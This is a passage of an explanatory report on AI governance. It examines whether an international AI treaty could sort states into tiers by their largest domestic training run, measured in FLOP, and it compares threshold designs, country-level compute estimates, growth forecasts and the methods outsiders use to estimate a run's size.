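# The largest domestic AI training run as a trigger for reclassifying states

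## What is a state's largest training run, and why would a treaty classify states by it?

A state's largest training run is the biggest computation that any developer in that state has carried out to train an AI model. An international treaty on AI could base the state's duties on the size of that run, measured in arithmetic operations, with larger runs bringing heavier duties.

A treaty needs some such measure because a few states have companies that build the most capable AI models and most have none. Identical duties would either burden states that have nothing to inspect or be too light for the few that do. Treaty drafters can avoid this by sorting states into tiers, with the same duties for every state in a tier. States in the lowest tier might file a yearly report, while those in the highest might have to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. Since a state with no large developer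 this year may have one next year, the treaty also needs a trigger, meaning a measured condition that starts a state's move to another tier, or at least a review of whether it should move.

### Training runs, FLOP and FLOP/s

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. A training run is the entire computation that sets those numbers, from the start to the finished model. Chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

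Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text or other data. Later stages make it more useful. In one of them, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run broadly enough to include all these stages. Other rules count less of the training, which can considerably change the measured size of a run.

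The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training computation to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the reading on the speedometer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

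Real runs fall short of this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The share of top speed that training actually achieves is the utilisation, and it completes the sum:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed per chip} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilisation}$$

American rules repeatedly use the figure 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 29 days to perform that many operations.

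### The indicator as a formula

Write *C(r)* for the training compute of a run *r*, and *R_s(t)* for the set of all runs that the treaty attributes to state *s* in period *t*. The state's largest domestic run is then

$$L_s(t) = \max_{r \in R_s(t)} C(r)$$

With a fixed threshold, the trigger fires when the state's largest training run, *L_s(t)*, exceeds a set number of FLOP, such as 10^26. With a relative threshold, it fires when *L_s(t)* exceeds some fraction, such as one tenth, of the largest run anywhere in the world.

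The formula counts only a state's largest run. Suppose one state has a single run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and another has fifty runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. The second state has done more than twenty times as much training, but only the first crosses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The period *t* determines whether a state can later move back down. If *t* covers the past two years, a state whose developers stop training at scale drops back once its last big run is more than two years old, but if *t* reaches back to the treaty's entry into force, states can only move up.

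The choice between a fixed and a relative line determines how many states are in the top tier as runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and two had taken more than 10^26. Extrapolating from past growth, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower line by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one. Its median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest run is steadier, at 14 to 16 a year. These are counts of models, and one state may account for many of them. Still, a fixed line that covers very few states at first would eventually include any state with a moderately rich developer if nobody revised it.

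A relative line avoids that drift, but a state could leave the top tier without cutting back its own training, just because a developer elsewhere trained a much larger model. The fraction also corresponds to a time lag. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year. At that rate, a line at one tenth of the world's largest run would include any state less than about 20 months behind the leader.

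### The case for counting FLOP

Regulators already use training compute to pick out individual models for attention, and most of the arguments for doing so also apply to classifying states.

The main reason is that models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, together with parameters and data, a pattern they call scaling laws. Performance on concrete tasks also improves, but much less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Its smaller versions could hardly add or multiply, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The size of a run is therefore a fair guide to a model's general strength but a poor guide to its specific abilities.

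A developer can also estimate a training run's FLOP before it begins, because chips and time have to be booked in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* prefers FLOP limits to capability limits largely for this reason, since a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once someone has made it. This is a strong argument for a ban on large runs, but a weaker one for a tier test based on finished runs, unless states also have to declare the runs they plan.

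Rival governments probably care most about whether they can verify the size of a training run. Heim and Koessler note that outside parties such as cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's proprietary methods. A government that would never hand over a model for examination might accept a count of the chips and hours used to train it. The hardware for the largest runs is also hard to hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) observes that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run.

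Training compute costs money, so a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, and would exempt states with no larger developers. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, which a great many organisations can afford. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much better at singling out wealthy developers.

Heim and Koessler add that evading a compute threshold is partly self-defeating, because a developer that uses less compute to stay under it will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. A state that limited its training runs to escape treaty duties would also end up with weaker models.

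### A filter, and an imperfect one

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds but call compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk. The relation between compute and risk also changes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. On that trend, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Heim and Koessler also report estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

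Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a developer can also let a finished model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, so a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24. In each of these cases, a state with a modest largest run has better AI than the indicator suggests. The indicator can also overestimate a state's AI, because a developer with poor data and algorithms may use a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model.

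Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to regulate by. Heim and Koessler answer that this overlooks the threshold's purpose, which is to serve as an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should determine which safeguards a model needs. This seems right to me for models, but it only supports the modest use of thresholds to pick out which models to examine more closely.

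Applied to states, Heim and Koessler's recommendation supports a trigger that opens a review of a state's tier. A treaty that moved states between tiers automatically would rely on compute more heavily than they recommend.

The threshold would also need updating. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it, lowering it whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute.

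### What existing rules classify

Lawmakers have so far attached compute thresholds to models and the companies that make them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the current text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and is responsible for amending the threshold as technology changes.

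In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same threshold. The law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. SB 53 also uses revenue to sort developers into two classes. According to the bill summary on BillTrack50, a "large" frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

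Proposals for international agreements mostly follow the same pattern with lower numbers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed those published since 2023 and found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals have several bands. In one, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10^25. Every model in a band is treated the same, wherever its developer is.

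MIRI's example agreement, drafted by Scher and colleagues, sets FLOP limits without ranking its members by them. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and monitoring. These limits bind "each Party" and every entity in its jurisdiction, as they did in the earlier wording of *Article IV*. Scher and colleagues compare them to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons for both the United States and the Soviet Union.

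Elsewhere, the draft treats states very unequally. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and inspectors from both must approve every monitored run in person. Council members also pay for the regular budget. But the draft names these two states rather than selecting them by a measurement, and no measurement would give a third state the same position.

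The closest thing to a system of tiers for states came from American export controls. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen named partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Macau and the countries on an existing arms-embargo list, including China, stayed under strict controls. Every other country got a default allocation of chips for 2025 to 2027 totaling 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 50,000 H100s.

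The rule sorted countries by list and limited their hardware imports by speed, measured in FLOP/s. Officials chose the eighteen partners for their safeguards against chip diversion and for how their firms were likely to use advanced AI. The largest training runs mattered only in setting allocations for approved data-centre companies outside the partner group. The bureau worked out what size of cluster the biggest models would require and set the allocation about 12 months behind it. Run size determined how many chips these companies could have, but did not affect which group their countries belonged to.

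Two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". A published FLOP threshold might cause less offence than a list of countries, since any government could work out what would take it over the line. Countries wanted to be in the export rule's top group because its members got more chips, whereas a treaty with heavier duties for advanced states would give governments a reason to stay below the line, or to appear to.

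No treaty in force and no prominent draft classifies states by their largest training run. In September 2026, Ansari still described the thresholds then in force as regulating individual trained models. Classifying states this way is a possible design that would combine a numerical threshold from rules about models with tiers of states from a rule about chips.

That borrowing requires an extra inference. An EU official uses a run above 10^25 FLOP to draw a conclusion about the resulting model, but a treaty body would have to use it to draw a conclusion about a state. It would first infer that the developer had the chips, money and engineers to complete the run and could presumably do it again. It would then have to assume that the government can direct that ability, or at least answer for it, and that one company's ability is a fair sign of how advanced the country's AI is. Scaling laws lend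 some support to the first step but are irrelevant to the second, which depends on who owned the chips, where they were located, who directed the run, and what else the country's developers can do.

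## Which states would this indicator pick out today?

According to figures public in December 2026, only the United States has a training run above 10^26 FLOP. China, France and Saudi Arabia each have at least one above 10^25. Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have runs between 10^24 and 10^25. Most of the figures for the largest runs are outsiders' estimates, and several are more than two years old.

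### The largest known run in each state

The best public record of training compute is the database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: 26 from the United States (counting Google DeepMind as American), four from China, two from France and one from Saudi Arabia. Developers seldom publish the compute used for models of this size, so Epoch estimates it from their hardware or data, or from the model's test scores if neither is known.

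The American record has since risen. A later summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 FLOP. Bhatia adds that these figures are estimates because the big companies don't give details of how they train their models.

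China's largest known training run produced GLM-4-Plus, which Zhipu AI released in August 2024. Epoch estimates from the model's test scores that the run used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro is lower, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch has more confidence in that figure because it is based on the model's size and training data.

Newer Chinese models are much better, but their training runs are not clearly larger. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion of these as active, meaning that the model uses that many to process each token (a fragment of text). Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so Moonshot would have needed about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 160 trillion to reach 10^26.

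Moonshot did not disclose Kimi K3's training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, but said that its training had become about 2.5 times as efficient. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The highest count in a comparison in *ÜberWeb* (2026) is 36 trillion, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With 36 trillion tokens, Kimi K3's pretraining would have come to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still below GLM-4-Plus.

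France's entry is Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Saudi Arabia's is Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25. Both also date from 2024. Epoch grades both estimates as low-precision, and a small downward correction to Metabrain's would put Saudi Arabia below the 10^25 threshold.

Developers themselves publish much more about training runs below 10^25 FLOP. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss public model, gives 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, calculated by counting the operations in each part of the model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The university used the most compute on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The flagship has over ten times as many parameters but took half as much compute, because it activates about 23 billion of them at a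 time and was trained on less data. The Emirates' classification under a treaty would therefore depend on a model that the university ranks second.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the training compute of two South Korean models, both by SK Telecom. A.X K2 used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and its predecessor, A.X K1, used about 2.0 × 10^24. The larger figure is a minimum for South Korea, since *Motif 3* (2026) describes another Korean model that was trained on more data than either.

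| State | Largest known run | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | almost 10^27 | Outside estimate |
| China | GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from test scores |
| France | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from hardware and test scores |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Outside estimate from model size and data |
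| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | Developers' own figure |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon 32B | November 2026 | 4.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from developers' model size and data |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | 2026 | at least 2.0 × 10^24 | Calculated from developer's model size and data |

Japan and India may also belong in the table. The larger of the two runs in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, comes to about 5.4 × 10^23, but other Japanese developers may have done larger runs. For India, *ÜberWeb* gives 4.8 × 10^22 for Sarvam-1, a small model and a poor guide to what the country can do now.

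Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses Epoch's data on models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and assigns each model to the country where its authors' main organisation is located. Our World in Data's August 2026 list of countries with such a model includes Canada but not India. None of the 33 models Epoch listed above 10^25 FLOP was Canadian.

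Britain's position depends on how the indicator classifies Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Epoch estimates that training DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that run counted as British, Britain would rank above China.

### Who falls on which side of the line

Using these figures, a treaty body would have drawn up the top tiers below, counting every run to date and treating Google DeepMind's runs as American.

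| Line | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 10^25 FLOP | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia |
| Fixed, 10^26 FLOP | None | United States | United States |
| One tenth of the largest run | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | United States | United States |

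The relative line was 5 × 10^24 at the end of 2024, when Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the largest known run. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and the line rose ninefold in a day. This pushed China, France and Saudi Arabia out of the top tier. Grok 4 had raised the line to about 5 × 10^25 by the end of 2025, and with GPT-6 Astra it is now close to 10^26, where it has the same effect as the higher fixed line.

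Both of those lines produce a top tier with one member. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting duties that China escapes, especially when the two are so close in capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3 was about four to five months behind the best American models on Epoch's capabilities index, though it argues that this understates the real gap.

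A tier containing only the United States and China would need a threshold between France's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and China's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Those figures differ by a factor of 1.7, but Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so France's largest run may be bigger than China's.

The choice of period matters as much as the choice of threshold. If the treaty counted only runs from the past two years, GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro and all the French and Saudi models on Epoch's list would now be too old. China would stay above 10^25 because of Huawei's Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, which Epoch puts at 1.1 × 10^25. France and Saudi Arabia would leave the tier unless their developers had trained something comparable since.

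A state's newest model doesn't always come from its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI could have put more compute into GPT-5 but was under pressure to release it quickly. If the indicator counted only runs from a short recent period, a state's score could fall while its developers were still improving their models.

### What growth does to each kind of line

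Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months. The trend describes the five largest models at any given time.

If developers elsewhere kept up that pace, more states would soon reach a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Switzerland would reach it about three months after Apertus, the United Arab Emirates about six months after K2-Horizon, and South Korea a year after A.X K1. But smaller developers may not increase their compute as fast as frontier developers do. SK Telecom's second model used less compute than its first because the company planned it around a fixed budget of 512 Nvidia chips for about 70 days. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer's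 *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

With a relative line, a state has to keep growing just to stay in the top tier. Suppose its largest run is a fraction *f* of the world's largest, it then stops scaling up, and the world's largest run grows by a factor *g* each year. It will fall below one tenth of the frontier after

$$t = \frac{\ln(10f)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

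A state that matched the frontier (*f* = 1) and then stopped scaling up would drop out after ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months, if the frontier grew fivefold a year. It would drop out after 15 months at sixfold growth and 20 months at fourfold. A state that stopped at half the frontier would drop out after one year at fivefold growth.

The record has recently grown far more slowly than the trend. GPT-6 Astra came out 19 months after Grok-3 and used only a little over twice as much compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^27. At the actual pace of about 1.6-fold a year, a state that matched the frontier and then stopped would stay in the top tier for more than four and a half years. Drafters who chose one tenth because it meant a lag of 17 months could therefore get a much longer lag than they intended.

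The slower growth may be real, or there may be larger runs that outsiders haven't been able to estimate. Either way, growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening their training runs, according to Epoch AI, which attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Developers could also compensate by using more chips.

A relative line also poses a practical difficulty because it depends on the size of one run, probably in a foreign country, and an error in that figure moves the line for every state. If GPT-6 Astra had actually taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 would be the largest run and the line would be half as high.

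Kumar and Manning suggest a workable version for models, in which a regulator sets the threshold based on the largest model at the start of a period and keeps it fixed for the next three months. A treaty body could do the same for states, perhaps once a year. Governments would then know the threshold in advance, and a surprise release such as Grok-3 could not change their tier between updates.

### How many models, and how many states?

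Kumar and Manning's forecasts, based on Epoch's data, show the same contrast year by year. The table below gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only models released that year.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
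| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a similar forecast, in which about 10 models exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The count for 2027 ranges from 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment to 80 in its optimistic one, and the count for 2030 ranges from 61 to 528. Epoch counts only notable models, such as those that set a record on a test or have a great many users.

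Events so far fit these forecasts but are only a weak test of them. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch had found 24. By mid-2025 Epoch had listed 33, plus another 22 that may have been above the threshold. Any total from 33 to 55 was therefore defensible, and that whole span falls within the forecast range for the end of 2025.

The mid-2025 list had two models above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though Epoch called its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 also crossed that threshold that summer. The forecast of zero to five models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 holds whether GPT-6 Astra is just under that threshold or just over it.

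The count near the frontier stays steadier because the largest run and the total compute used for training tend to grow together. If both grow fourfold, there is room for about as many runs near the top as before. Kumar and Manning calculate that training all the models in their data took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra alone took 5 × 10^25 of that, and runs within a factor of ten of it took about 90 per cent of the total. A fixed threshold, by contrast, falls further below the largest run over time. Epoch expects 10^26 FLOP to go from the size of the largest run in 2025 to that of an average notable model in 2030.

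The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is steadier but still varies. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56, depending on how many companies can still afford to compete.

Between the end of 2024 and mid-2025, Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP grew by nine, but none came from a new state. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, used Epoch's data up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. A fixed threshold would quickly give inspectors in those two countries more models to deal with, but it would add states to the top tier only as fast as developers elsewhere could find the money and chips.

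### Runs missing from the public record

Epoch can include only models that the public knows about, so it would miss a model that a defence ministry trained in secret or one that a company used internally and never announced. Epoch argued in 2025 that the largest models at any time are usually public. That assumption is less safe now, since scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have been holding back their most capable models because the legal position on releasing them is uncertain.

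The record is also uneven between countries. Epoch AI says it has made a special effort to find Chinese models, but its coverage of them may still be worse. Smaller runs are easy to miss anywhere. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. A treaty that set its lowest threshold at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP would need much better records to classify states such as Japan and India.

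Hardware gives some idea of how large a hidden run could be. Epoch AI puts the biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its *Our latest work* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that, or about 105,000. If Huawei used the whole site for one run for 100 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would use about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times as much as China's largest known run, and enough to put China in the top tier under every threshold considered here.

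There is no public evidence of such a run. But the same calculation for Colossus 2 gives about 5 × 10^27, and a secret American run of that size would raise a relative threshold to 5 × 10^26. If both runs existed and the treaty body found out about them, China would be above the fixed threshold of 10^26 but below the relative one.

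## How accurately can outsiders estimate the size of a run?

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, outsiders can usually estimate the training compute to within a factor of two. Developers of the largest models rarely publish either, so estimates of their runs may be wrong by a factor of three, ten or more. Outsiders can also use satellite images and power figures to estimate the largest run a data centre could have carried out, but this upper limit is often many times larger than the actual run.

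### Four methods and their errors

The hardware method, described earlier, multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and utilisation. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent and the usual length of a leading run at two to four months. An outsider who knows only the number and type of chips a developer used could therefore reach estimates that differ sixfold, since utilisation varies threefold and length twofold.

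Not knowing the number format can add another factor of two to the error. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and they typically perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In 2025, 16-bit training was standard, at least among developers who published their methods, but 8-bit training was becoming more common.

Epoch AI used the hardware method to estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips, which would perform that many operations in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

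The architecture method counts the arithmetic itself, at the rate already applied to Kimi K3 of about six operations per active parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model. The other four go on working back through it to find out how each parameter should change. With *N* active parameters and *D* training tokens, this gives

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

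Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This formula omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues report that a fuller calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 per cent more. The hardware figures are also consistent with the estimate. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which would need about 68 days at 40 per cent utilisation to do that much computation.

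Misunderstanding the model causes larger errors. Using all of Kimi K3's parameters in the formula, instead of only the active ones, would overestimate its pretraining compute by a factor of 27. Some authors also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result.

According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, mainly because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's secrets. They cite an earlier comparison in which the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

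The cost method converts a training budget into chip-hours and then into FLOP. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large this way, dividing the known training cost by the cloud company Scaleway's prices, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch had less information about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since Anthropic's comments suggested only that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate for that model ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold spread.

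Even a precise budget can give a wrong estimate of a run's size, because the price of computing varies. Erben and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's effective price in 2024 at about $2 per hour for the equivalent of one H100. At that price and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million. A reported budget may also include salaries or failed experiments.

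The least reliable method estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI plots the scores of models with known training compute on one test against their compute, and fits an S-shaped curve. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model being estimated, repeats this for other tests, and takes the median.

Epoch checked the method by removing models with known compute one at a time and estimating each from the rest:

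| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen2.5 72B was below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its estimate was above it. The same happened to a Llama 3 model when Epoch removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

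The size estimate for GLM-4-Plus, China's largest known run, relies on this method. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of five in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which could place China below the lower fixed threshold or above the higher one.

The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of efficient models, since they score better than their compute would suggest. The error grows as algorithms improve. Epoch declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model came out later than those Epoch would have compared it with.

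Epoch also doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models can score higher by working longer on a problem. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores from 43 to 57 for that model on the same index, depending on how much effort the user tells it to make, even though the training compute is identical.

### How far to trust the published figures

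Epoch's database grades its estimates by confidence, and each grade stands for a 90 per cent interval. According to Our World in Data, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of about 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31.

Epoch gives its top grade to estimates based on specific technical details from a reliable source, such as a developer's statement in a technical paper that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that run comes to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of three either way gives a range of 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. So even a top-grade estimate may not settle whether a run crossed 10^26 FLOP.

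Epoch grades an estimate "likely" if the method is sound but the inputs are weaker, such as a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast or the size of a data centre. Its "speculative" estimates include those based on other models of similar ability. Each database entry gets a single grade for compute, parameters and training data, set by the most uncertain of the three, so a compute figure may be more reliable than its grade indicates.

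Later disclosures occasionally allow outsiders to check an estimate. The American company Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2 with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and later that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. Forty per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would mean that the newer, better model used less compute than its predecessor. Epoch found this implausible and entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5 instead.

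If Epoch was right to do so and Inflection's percentage was correct, GPT-4 must have taken at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch's estimate is at least 16 per cent too low. That is a small error by the standards of the field. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Inflection was describing a competitor's model and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, provided another partial check when he put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Epoch had inferred from the model's scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, that would cost about $50 million. Amodei's remark is consistent with Epoch's estimate, but it would also be consistent with one half as large.

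### GPT-6 Astra by the hardware method

The largest known American run shows how much an outsider has to assume. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. (GPUs are the type of chip on which most developers train models.)

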